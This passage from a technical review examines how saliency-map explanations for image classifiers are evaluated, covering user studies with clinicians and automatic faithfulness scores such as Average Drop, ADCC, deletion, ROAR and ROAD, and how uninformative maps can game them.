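Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias, because people who are shown an explanation tend to accept the answer. They had no group judge the predictions without maps, reasoning that with the species names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging. People may instead assume that a classifier is usually right. If so, the maps did not create the misplaced trust, but they did little to correct it.

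To make this bias less likely, Kim and colleagues also showed participants four Grad-CAM maps of the same bird, each for a different species, and asked which map was for the correct species. Participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. Even faithful maps could lead to the lower figure, because they explain the classifier's scores, and if those scores favour the wrong species, the maps may well do so too.

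A fairer test of a saliency map is whether people can tell from it which species the classifier chose. Participants identified the chosen species 69.2% of the time when the classifier was correct and 53.6% when it was not. So people could get some information about the classifier from the maps, even though the maps barely helped them judge whether its answer was correct.

Participants across the 19 studies still valued the explanations. They said they would prefer a classifier without explanations only if its accuracy were 6.2% higher for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9% higher for a high-risk use such as autonomous driving.

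### Radiologists' outlines as a standard

Many medical studies check whether the map highlights the area where an expert would look, without examining the user's decision. For the CheXlocalize benchmark, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion, in a test set of 668 chest X-rays. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings to provide a human baseline for how closely experts agree. The study compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion.

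The main score was intersection over union, which is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. A second score, the hit rate, was how often the brightest point of the map, or a single point chosen by the radiologist, fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven saliency methods, but across the ten findings it was on average 24% worse than the human benchmark on intersection over union and 29% worse on hit rate.

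The gap was largest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% below the radiologists'. Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregular findings, which makes sense because its map is enlarged from a 14-by-14 grid. Its overlap was higher than the radiologists' for consolidation and atelectasis, so the radiologists' outlines are an uncertain standard for findings with vague edges.

The overlap depends little on the network's accuracy, as the result for pacemakers, tubes and other devices shows. The network detected these devices with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the overlap was only 0.163, and the brightest point fell on a device just 35.5% of the time. The network may have recognised devices from something nearby, or Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong place. The outlines are not enough to tell which, because they record where the device is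 and not what the network used.

Overlap with an outline therefore measures plausibility. Suppose a network detects an enlarged heart from its left edge alone, which makes up a fifth of the heart's area. A faithful map would mark only that edge and have an overlap of 0.2. A program that drew the whole heart on every X-ray, without using the network, would score 1. The benchmark is still useful to a radiologist who wants the map to locate the disease, and its results are a good reason not to rely on these maps for that.

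### When a faithful map looks wrong

People who rate saliency maps by eye also judge them against an imagined outline of the object. Domeniconi and colleagues call the result expectation bias, in which a user who expects to see the object highlighted will give a low rating to a map that correctly shows a shortcut.

People who approve of any saliency map that falls on the bird can misjudge both the method that produced the map and the network it is meant to explain. Suppose a network relies on the water in 40 of 100 photographs and on the bird in the other 60. One method marks whichever the network used, while another always marks the bird. These raters will approve 60 maps from the first method and all 100 from the second, so a vote among them would pick the wrong method. If they then use that method to inspect the network, they will see 100 maps that mark the bird and no sign that the network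 sometimes relies on the water.

Users who expect a saliency map to highlight the bird can benefit from that expectation when they inspect the network with a faithful method. A highlighted lake surprises them, and they can ask why the network relies on it. The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study reacted this way to highlighted snow. But a user may also blame the map instead of the classifier, or dismiss a correct answer because the map looks odd.

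In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from networks trained in different ways on statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A high rating shows that the map persuaded the student, but a plausible map can do that even if it is unfaithful to the model.

In one case from *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), readers may have rejected an AI system's correct answer because of its heat map. Eight readers had judged a lesion benign. Two weeks later, they saw it again with the system's output, including a heat map, which correctly called it malignant. Seven of the eight thought the system had focused on the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis. They might have kept it even without the heat map. The paper presents this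 as one of four controversial cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often such rejections happen.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* is a study with clinical geneticists. For a photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome, the AI was right and the map highlighted the slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the condition. Participants who saw the map improved more, and were more confident, than those who saw only the AI's answer. A map highlighting a familiar sign could have been just as persuasive if the AI had been wrong.

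Some users also expect a map to show something other than the reasons for a decision. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, a surgeon objected that the maps highlighted obvious anatomical boundaries more than the neighbouring areas where surgery is most dangerous. This is a good reason to want a different display, but the maps may still have fairly represented what the network used.

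The evidence for expectation bias is mixed. In HIVE, participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM map located the object. If participants simply preferred maps that highlighted the object, the two should have been correlated, unless most of the maps located the object about equally well.

### Clinicians who receive biased advice

A randomised study by Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding and others, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, tested whether image explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive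 pulmonary disease. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed with AI.

| AI model | Predictions only | Predictions with image explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy clinicians lost with the biased model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have slightly reduced accuracy or undone more than half of the harm. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been more accurate with no AI. According to Jabbour, the problem is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

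More recent findings are mostly similar. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them heat maps or similar displays. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used designs meant to make clinicians reconsider, such as showing similar past cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis.

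The better-designed studies in the review found little benefit from heat maps. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and the map added 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. When the maps led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong. In an emergency department, 45 physicians who received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps during routine work did not change their diagnoses.

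Some results are far more favourable. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM maps raised the accuracy of three radiologists from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 CT images and cut their reading time by about a quarter. But the radiologists always read the images without maps first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the maps from the effect of seeing the scans a second time.

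The largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues discuss, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, tested heat maps that researchers had drawn by hand. The maps did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong AI suggestions, so a more accurate saliency method might not have helped them either. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe, which may partly explain why the maps did not help.

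## Scores based on confidence in the masked image, and their repair

Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so papers that propose a saliency method usually rank it with automatic scores. The most common scores compare the classifier's confidence on the original photograph with its confidence on a masked version, made by multiplying the photograph by the map. *JAFAR* (2025), which introduces a way to enlarge feature maps, still reports four scores of this kind.

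### Drop, increase and gain

Let $y_i$ be the confidence in the chosen class on photograph $i$, and $o_i$ the confidence after masking. Write $[x]_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ photographs, three of the scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Average Drop}&=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i\frac{[y_i-o_i]_+}{y_i}\\
\text{Average Increase}&=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbf 1[o_i>y_i]\\
\text{Average Gain}&=\frac{100}{N}\sum_i\frac{[o_i-y_i]_+}{1-y_i}
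\end{aligned}$$

Average Drop is the share of the original confidence that masking removes, so lower is better. Average Increase is the percentage of photographs on which masking raises confidence, however slightly. Average Gain, which Zhang and colleagues introduced along with Opti-CAM, is the share of the gap between the original confidence and 100% that masking closes. In an example from Torres Figueroa, confidence falls from 0.8756 to 0.7442, which is a drop of 15% and counts as zero in the other two scores.

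The earlier toy example, a photograph of a bird, water and clutter, shows what raises these scores. Both classifiers have a confidence of 0.88 on the whole photograph, but one relies mainly on the water and the other almost entirely on the bird.

| What stays visible | Relies on water: drop | Relies on water: gain | Relies on the bird: drop | Relies on the bird: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird alone | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
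| Water alone | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Bird and water | 0% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

For the classifier that relies on water, all three scores rate the bird-and-water map above the map of the bird alone. This ranking is right if the aim is to find what raises the classifier's score, but not if it is to locate the bird. The bird-and-water map also scores higher for the other classifier, with an Average Gain of 8% compared with 0%. A map that includes some background can therefore outscore a tighter one even when the background mattered very little to the classifier.

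The drop can also be zero even when the hidden parts affect the logit, because their effects can cancel. With the first classifier, the bird adds 1 to the logit and the clutter subtracts 1, so hiding both and leaving only the water keeps the confidence at 0.88.

Published formulas for these scores differ. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, by Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, divides the drop by the confidence on the whole photograph, as above. The formula printed by Domeniconi and colleagues divides it by the confidence on the masked photograph, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 is a drop of 800% instead of 89%. Sicre prints Average Gain with $y_i$ in the denominator, which would change the 60% in the table to 8%.

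Xplique's *Average Gain*, a software library's documentation page, uses $1-y_i$ as the denominator and includes a warning to convert logits to confidences first. The library does not do this by default. Without the conversion, the bird-and-water mask in the toy example raises the logit from 2 to 3, and the formula gives (3 − 2)/(1 − 2), a "gain" of −100%.

### A map of ones

The easiest way for a map to avoid lowering the classifier's confidence is to hide none of the image. Poppi and colleagues made this point with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top left pixel. The single 0 is there because software cannot rescale a constant map to run from 0 to 1. They scored Fake-CAM on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The table compares it with Score-CAM, the real method that did best on both scores in every network.

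| Network | Drop, Fake-CAM | Drop, Score-CAM | Increase, Fake-CAM | Increase, Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.15% | 26.1% | 45.5% | 24.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.24% | 12.8% | 45.4% | 40.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38% | 8.6% | 47.5% | 46.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.36% | 7.2% | 44.0% | 47.9% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 0.34% | 7.2% | 46.7% | 45.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 0.26% | 5.4% | 42.4% | 47.7% |

Fake-CAM changes only one corner pixel, so confidence drops very little. The change raises confidence about as often as it lowers it, and Average Increase counts a rise of any size, so Fake-CAM scores close to 50%. An Average Increase of 46% can therefore mean that a map raised confidence a lot on nearly half the photographs, or that it barely changed confidence on any of them.

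Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both scores for every network. This is true of Average Drop, but Score-CAM had a higher Average Increase on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. These exceptions do little to defend the scores, because Fake-CAM's map contains no information and should have come last every time.

Fake-CAM also does implausibly well on one test of whether maps locate the object. With ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues found that the brightest point of its map was on the object in 99.8% of images, compared with 69.8% for Grad-CAM. Nearly every pixel in Fake-CAM's map ties for brightest, so the scoring program presumably counts a hit if any tied pixel lies on the object.

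### Measuring the size of the rise

Zhang and colleagues proposed Average Gain as a repair. On ResNet-50, it was 1.6% for Fake-CAM, 26.6% for Score-CAM and 68.8% for Opti-CAM. Photographs on which confidence doesn't rise add zero, so dividing Average Gain by Average Increase gives the mean gain on the rest. This is about 3% of the possible rise in confidence for Fake-CAM, 47% for Score-CAM and 74% for Opti-CAM. Measuring the size of the rises separates Fake-CAM's empty map from the real ones much better than counting them does.

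Average Gain works less well on networks where real methods rarely raise confidence. On ViT-B, a vision transformer, Layer-CAM's map lost 82% of the confidence and Fake-CAM's lost 0.3%, but their gains were 0.2% and 0.4% respectively. On such networks, Average Gain cannot distinguish a map that hides everything useful from one that hides nothing, so it has to be reported alongside Average Drop.

Dividing by the remaining room also makes the score very sensitive when the classifier is already sure. A rise from 0.998 to 0.999 counts as a 50% gain, the same as a rise from 0.5 to 0.75, while the reverse change counts as a drop of only 0.1%. Fake-CAM's 1.6% may come partly from tiny changes on photographs the classifier was already sure about.

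The scores also aren't comparable between networks. Doubling every logit in the classifier that relies on water leaves the label of every photograph unchanged, and the water still counts for twice as much as the bird. But the drop for the bird alone falls from 17% to 10%, and the gain for the bird and water rises from 60% to 86%.

Something similar may happen with trained networks. In a ResNet-50 trained on the CUB birds, Torres Figueroa replaced the averaging step with a form of attention. Grad-CAM's Average Gain rose from 10.3% to 17.6%, while its Average Drop barely changed, from 10.9% to 10.4%. The new network may have produced better maps, or its confidence may simply have responded differently to darkened photographs.

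It is also unclear why a rise in confidence should count in a map's favour. Torres Figueroa introduces the scores with the principle that an explanation should have similar predictive properties to the original image. By that standard, a jump in confidence after masking is a mismatch. The scores can also favour a mask for a wrong answer. Among Suhail and colleagues' masks, the one for a charger that a classifier mistook for a radio has a gain of 88%, which is a better score than the 79% for a correctly classified jackfruit.

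### Penalising large maps

Poppi and colleagues' own repair, Average DCC or ADCC, combines the drop with two other quantities. The first is coherency. They mask the photograph, compute a new map from the result with the same method, and correlate it with the original map. They then rescale the correlation from its usual range of −1 to 1 so that it runs from 0 to 1. The second is complexity, which is the average value of the map and so a rough measure of how much of the photograph it keeps. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, with complexity and drop subtracted from 1 so that higher is always better:

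$$\text{ADCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{drop}}}$$

For a photograph of a tricycle classified by VGG-16, Score-CAM's map had a coherency of 96.79%, a complexity of 9.91% and a drop of 38.51%, so

$$\text{ADCC}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.9679}+\frac{1}{0.9009}+\frac{1}{0.6149}}=\frac{3}{1.033+1.110+1.626}\approx 79.6\%$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if any one part is low. Grad-CAM's map of the same tricycle was compact and fairly coherent, but masking the image with it cut the classifier's confidence by 93.26%. An ordinary average of the three parts of its score would be 58%, while its ADCC is 17%. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost exactly 1, which brings one part close to 0 and lowers its ADCC to 0.01%.

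The denominator that Domeniconi and colleagues print for the drop is probably a misprint. With the masked confidence in the denominator, as printed, Grad-CAM's drop for the tricycle would be about 1,384%, the last term of the formula would be negative, and the ADCC would be 128%. Score-CAM's map would get only 62%, even though it lost far less confidence.

On the whole validation set with VGG-16, Score-CAM had an ADCC of 81.7%, Grad-CAM++ 75.7% and Grad-CAM 53.5%. On the two ResNeXt networks, Grad-CAM had the highest ADCC, mostly because its maps were smaller.

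A preference for small maps is poorly suited to testing whether a classifier uses the background. In the toy photograph, used again here, the bird fills 20% of the image, the water 50% and the clutter 30%, and the classifier relies on the water. The table assumes perfect coherency for every map.

| Map | Drop | Complexity | Average Gain | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird alone | 17% | 20% | 0% | 87% |
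| Water alone | 0% | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Everything at half brightness | 17% | 50% | 0% | 71% |
| Bird and water | 0% | 70% | 60% | 56% |
| Fake-CAM | 0% | 100% | 0% | about 0% |

Of the two repairs, Average Gain gives its highest score to the map that highlights both the bird and the water, while ADCC scores that map below every other except Fake-CAM. ADCC scores the map of the bird alone highest, although the water adds twice as much to the logit as the bird does. The map of the bird alone would also score highest for the classifier that relies on the bird, so in this example ADCC's top map is the same whether or not the classifier has learned the shortcut.

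The third row is a version of an objection from Domeniconi and colleagues. They made a map with a value of 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1, which keep the software's rescaling from changing the rest. The map is the same for every photograph, so its coherency is perfect. Its complexity is 50%, so ADCC depends only on how much the network's confidence drops when the picture is faded. If the drop is 10%, ADCC is 73%, higher than the 70% that Poppi and colleagues reported for Grad-CAM on ResNet-18.

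The half-valued map's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks (two older convolutional networks and two more recent designs). So ADCC rules out one empty map but not this one. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replace Average Drop with a test that removes pixels in order of importance.

Someone who wants to cheat can do better than half brightness. In the toy example, a map of 0.3 everywhere gets 79%, because the lower complexity outweighs the extra loss of confidence. A real network with a thousand classes would probably lose more confidence than this two-class example, but a cheater could find the best constant value by trial and error without looking at any photograph's content.

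### Winning on a score that the method optimises

In the formulas for Average Drop, Average Increase and Average Gain, the network fixes $y_i$, so the map can affect the scores only through $o_i$, and a higher $o_i$ never makes any of them worse. A method that searches for the map with the highest $o_i$ will therefore tend to do well on all three. Opti-CAM nearly does this by maximising the logit, which usually raises the confidence too. Xplique's documentation quotes its developers as saying that Opti-CAM directly optimises Average Gain.

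Opti-CAM's lead on the three scores therefore amounts to a single result. A method that found exactly the regions the network used on the original photograph would still score lower than Opti-CAM if some other mask made the network more confident.

The problem is general. Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025) describe SyCAM in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*. This program searches for a formula for the CAM weights that does well on whichever score the user chooses. For one image, they chose insertion, the score that restores pixels in the map's order. Score-CAM was the best existing method, and SyCAM found a formula that closely resembled it. For a chest X-ray, they chose overlap with an expert's outline, and SyCAM's map matched the outline better than the older methods' maps did.

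Luque-Cerpa and colleagues present this as a way to suit the map to the user's purpose and to remove human bias, but it moves the bias into the choice of score. They acknowledge that overlap scores assume the network relies on the outlined region. If the network had instead relied on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, tuning the formula to match the expert's outline would have favored maps that leave out the tag.

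A fairer test uses a score that the method did not optimise. Zhang and colleagues report both Average Gain and insertion for ResNet-50, where higher is better on each:

| Method | Average Gain | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Opti-CAM | 68.8 | 62.0 |
| Score-CAM | 26.6 | 65.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.6 | 66.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 16.0 | 66.0 |
| Layer-CAM | 15.0 | 67.0 |
| Extremal perturbations | 9.5 | 70.7 |
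| Fake-CAM | 1.6 | 50.7 |

Leaving out Fake-CAM, the ranking on insertion is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking on Average Gain. The reversal is less exact on VGG-16, where Layer-CAM came last on both. Insertion's bias towards sparse maps, which Sicre criticised, would explain why extremal perturbations, which are limited in area, come first on that score. Average Gain doesn't have this bias. Neither score shows which map is closer to what the network did, and a paper that reported only one would make its ranking look more certain than it is.

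Opti-CAM's maps are not compact. On ResNet-50, 30.5% of their total value fell inside the box around the object, compared with 28.5% for Fake-CAM, whose figure is the share of the image that the boxes cover. On ViT-B, the figures were 28.7% and 28.6%. By this measure alone, Opti-CAM's maps of a transformer pick out the object no better than a blank map, although they raised confidence on 90.1% of the photographs. The network may respond to context, as Zhang and colleagues argue, or to small changes in brightness spread across the picture. Confidence in the masked image would look the same in either case.

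### The same method in two studies

Even a single score can give unstable rankings. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found little consistency in how papers calculate such scores, and showed that the differences can change the results considerably. They also applied reliability measures from psychological testing and found that the scores could behave inconsistently from one saliency map to the next, so they warned against trusting rankings of methods based on them.

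Both complaints apply to the papers discussed here. Poppi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each report Average Drop on ImageNet's validation set. With ResNet-50, they agree on Score-CAM (8.6% in both) and nearly agree on Grad-CAM++ (12.8% and 12.9%). For Grad-CAM, however, the first study reports 33.0% and the second 12.2%, so Grad-CAM++ scores much better than Grad-CAM in the first study and slightly worse in the second. Because the scores for the other two methods match so closely, the most likely cause is that the two groups computed Grad-CAM's maps differently. On VGG-16, none of the scores match. Grad-CAM's drop, for example, is 66.4% in the first study and 14.2% in the second.

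The ranking of methods also changes from photograph to photograph. Poppi and colleagues report ADCC scores for two images classified by ResNet-50. On a plate of carbonara, Grad-CAM came first of four methods with 92.2%, and Smooth Grad-CAM++ came last with 67.1%. On a breakwater, Grad-CAM came third with 79.0%, while Smooth Grad-CAM++ came second with 82.4%, just behind Score-CAM. An average over 50,000 images doesn't show this variation, so the method with the best average may not give the best map for a given photograph.

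### Criticism from two of Opti-CAM's developers

Zhang, Torres Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) tested saliency maps with a range of methods and scores in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*. They conclude that existing evaluations do not compare maps fairly or meaningfully, because each score rests on unstated assumptions. Hanwei Zhang and Felipe Torres Figueroa both worked on Opti-CAM, so their criticism covers scores on which their own method had ranked first.

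The scores above rest on different assumptions. Average Drop and Average Gain rest on the assumption that a network's response to a darkened photograph fairly reflects what it does with a normal one. ADCC adds the assumption that a good explanation is small, and scoring a map by its overlap with an object's outline depends on the network using the object. If a lake drives the prediction, the first assumption can hold while the other two fail, so the same map of a Waterbirds photograph could come near the top of one ranking and the bottom of another.

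Zhang, Torres Figueroa and Hermanns also object that existing evaluations are not differentiable. If they mean that gradient methods cannot optimise them directly, this is true of Average Increase, which jumps when confidence crosses its original value, and of scores that sort the pixels. But Average Gain is smooth wherever masking raises confidence, which is partly why it is so easy to optimise.

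Their second conclusion is that the maps give too little information about a network's accuracy, the relationship between classes and the effect of changes to the image. The confidence scores don't measure accuracy either, because none of them uses the correct label. A network that classifies 60% of waterbirds on land correctly could have the same values for all four scores as one that classifies 90% correctly.

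Hinns and Martens cite the study for a related warning that even when a network uses a shortcut consistently, its maps may fail to show this on some photographs. A user could not identify those photographs from a good average on any of these scores.

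## Scores tested against known answers

Average Drop and similar scores are based on a single darkened photograph. Other scores use the map to rank the pixels, then remove or restore them step by step. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined the two best-known of these, deletion and insertion.

Deletion sets the highest-ranked pixels to a constant colour, then works down the ranking, running the classifier as it goes. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed, and lower is better. If confidence starts at 0.9 and falls in a straight line, the area is 0.09 if it reaches zero when 20% of the pixels are gone, and 0.45 if it reaches zero only at the last pixel. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, and higher is better.

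Every such score must replace the removed pixels with something, and the classifier may respond to the replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier can mistake an oval patch restored onto a plain canvas for a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion, where "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", they kept the constant colour because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained.

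Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such images.

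The filling can also hide the differences between maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* computed deletion scores, where lower is better, for a vision transformer that reads breast MRI scans. The table compares a random order of patches with three methods, including Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights.

| Order of removal | Filled with extreme black | Filled with the scan's darkest value | Patch left out of the calculation |
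|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |

With the black filling, which lies outside the range of real scans, all three methods look about as good as random. When patches are left out instead, which a transformer allows, the methods clearly differ from random. The paper concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the filling. The evidence for that is weaker, since the two best methods swap places but the differences between them are well within their confidence intervals. The study covers only one task, on which the classifier was right 57% of the time.

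### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They make a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the result. A larger drop in accuracy means a better map. On three large image collections, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

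Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to show what retraining corrects. Only four of the 16 features carried information about the label, and the researchers ranked those four last, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the uninformative features, which made the bad ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

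However, the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that accuracy may not fall if other features carry the same information. Suppose a network trained on Waterbirds relies on the background, and a faithful map marks exactly that. ROAR would grey out the backgrounds and train a new network, which would learn to recognise the birds. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on birds against plain grey had a worst-group accuracy of 95.5% on such images. So accuracy would hardly fall, and ROAR would give the faithful map a poor score.

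The shape of the removed area can also give away the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which a network classifies images by whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels marked by a good map leaves a hole where the object was, so a retrained network can still classify the image correctly. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks given only the shape of the removed area reached almost 80% accuracy with one kind of map, compared with 85% for networks trained on the full images.

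### Blending the holes into the picture

Rong and colleagues' own score, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\sum_{\text{4 direct}}x+\tfrac1{12}\sum_{\text{4 diagonal}}x$$

Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the filled-in pixels by their smoothness.

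Eight saliency methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When the removed pixels were filled with a constant colour and the classifier was retrained, the two rankings did not agree (rank correlation −0.01). With blended filling, the correlation was 0.61. Blended filling also made retraining mostly unnecessary, because rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Skipping retraining cut the computing time for one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

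ROAD probably removes a bird more effectively than a lake, because it fills removed pixels with the colours around them. A bird removed from the middle of a large lake disappears into the water. If a faithful map ranks part of the lake highest, however, ROAD replaces that part with smoother water, and the "waterbird" score may hardly change until most of the lake has gone. ROAD may therefore underrate a map that marks the water, though none of these studies tested it on a classifier known to use the background.

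Song, Cha and Seo (2023) conclude in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR and ROAD are also biased towards smooth maps over detailed ones. They slightly blurred the maps before scoring them, which improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, even though blurring cannot add information about the network.

A better score after blurring doesn't quite show that the scores were wrong, because averaging each pixel with its neighbours can make a noisy map more accurate even though it adds no information. Song and colleagues' test with random maps gives clearer evidence. They removed half of each image in the CUB birds dataset and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered random pixels, but 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle. Neither map had anything to do with the network, so the rectangle got a better ROAR score only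 because of its shape. CAM maps tend to have large, smooth highlights, which gives them an advantage over pixel-level gradients on such a score.

### Correcting the response to missing pixels

A different approach is to leave the damaged images as they are and correct the classifier's response to them. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that finds a tumour in a brain scan, then answers "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan and the tumour is still visible. Missingness bias is a systematic shift of this kind. They measure it by comparing how often the classifier gives each answer on damaged images ($p_c$) and on clean ones ($q_c$):

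$$\text{missingness bias}=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

If a classifier labels half of the clean scans "tumour" but only 10% of the damaged ones, the bias is 0.37. The bias depends only on how many scans get each label, so it would be zero for a classifier that mislabelled as many healthy scans as tumour scans.

Their method, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a small correction to its logits $z$:

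$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

They choose the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ so that the corrected answer on a damaged image matches the original answer on the clean one. With two classes, they need to fit only six numbers, and the search can't get stuck in a false optimum. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of the image that might be missing, because the bias grows with the damage.

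Across medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole network on damaged inputs. It also improved LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain-scan classifier. With MCal, the features these methods ranked highest better preserved the classifier's original confidence when only those features were kept.

MCal's correction has a drawback, because its training target is always the answer on the clean scan. It is trained to answer "tumour" even when the black patches cover the tumour. The correction is too simple to account for what was under the patches, so it mostly shifts the average output, but part of what it corrects is a proper response to lost evidence. The explanations also describe the corrected classifier, which differs slightly from the one in use.

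Sridhar and colleagues did not apply MCal to deletion or ROAD, but it could plausibly help there. If a Waterbirds classifier treats black areas as land, deletion will lower the "waterbird" score no matter which pixels the map marks. Subtracting the usual drop would give a better measure of what the chosen pixels contributed.

### Scores for finding the object

Localisation scores compare the map with a person's annotation, so they don't require damaged images. The pointing game counts how often the map's brightest point falls on the object, and its energy-based version measures the share of the map's total value that falls there. Other scores, such as intersection over union, first apply a threshold to turn the map into a highlighted region. The Dice coefficient divides twice the overlap between this region and the object by the sum of their areas. *SL-CBM* (2026) adds a version that divides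 the overlap by the highlighted area alone, because large highlighted regions can inflate the usual score.

Suppose a Waterbirds classifier uses only the water, and a photograph is 20% bird, 50% water and 30% shore. The table shows how three maps score against the outline of the bird.

| Map | Share of value on the bird | Intersection over union | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water (what the classifier used) | 0% | 0 | 0 |
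| Bird | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Whole photograph, evenly bright | 20% | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The faithful map gets the lowest possible score, below a map that contains no information. The map that highlights the bird gets the highest possible score, even though the bird had no effect on the classifier's output.

Petsiuk and colleagues made this objection in 2018, giving the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. *SVD-Fusion CAM* makes the same point in 2026 but still reports localisation scores, alongside insertion and deletion scores.

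### Do the scores repeat themselves?

Without a known answer, researchers can at least check whether a score is consistent. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed the idea from psychological testing, where different examiners should rank the same people in roughly the same order. Here each photograph is an examiner and the saliency methods are the people. A standard measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha,

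$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is what chance would produce. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

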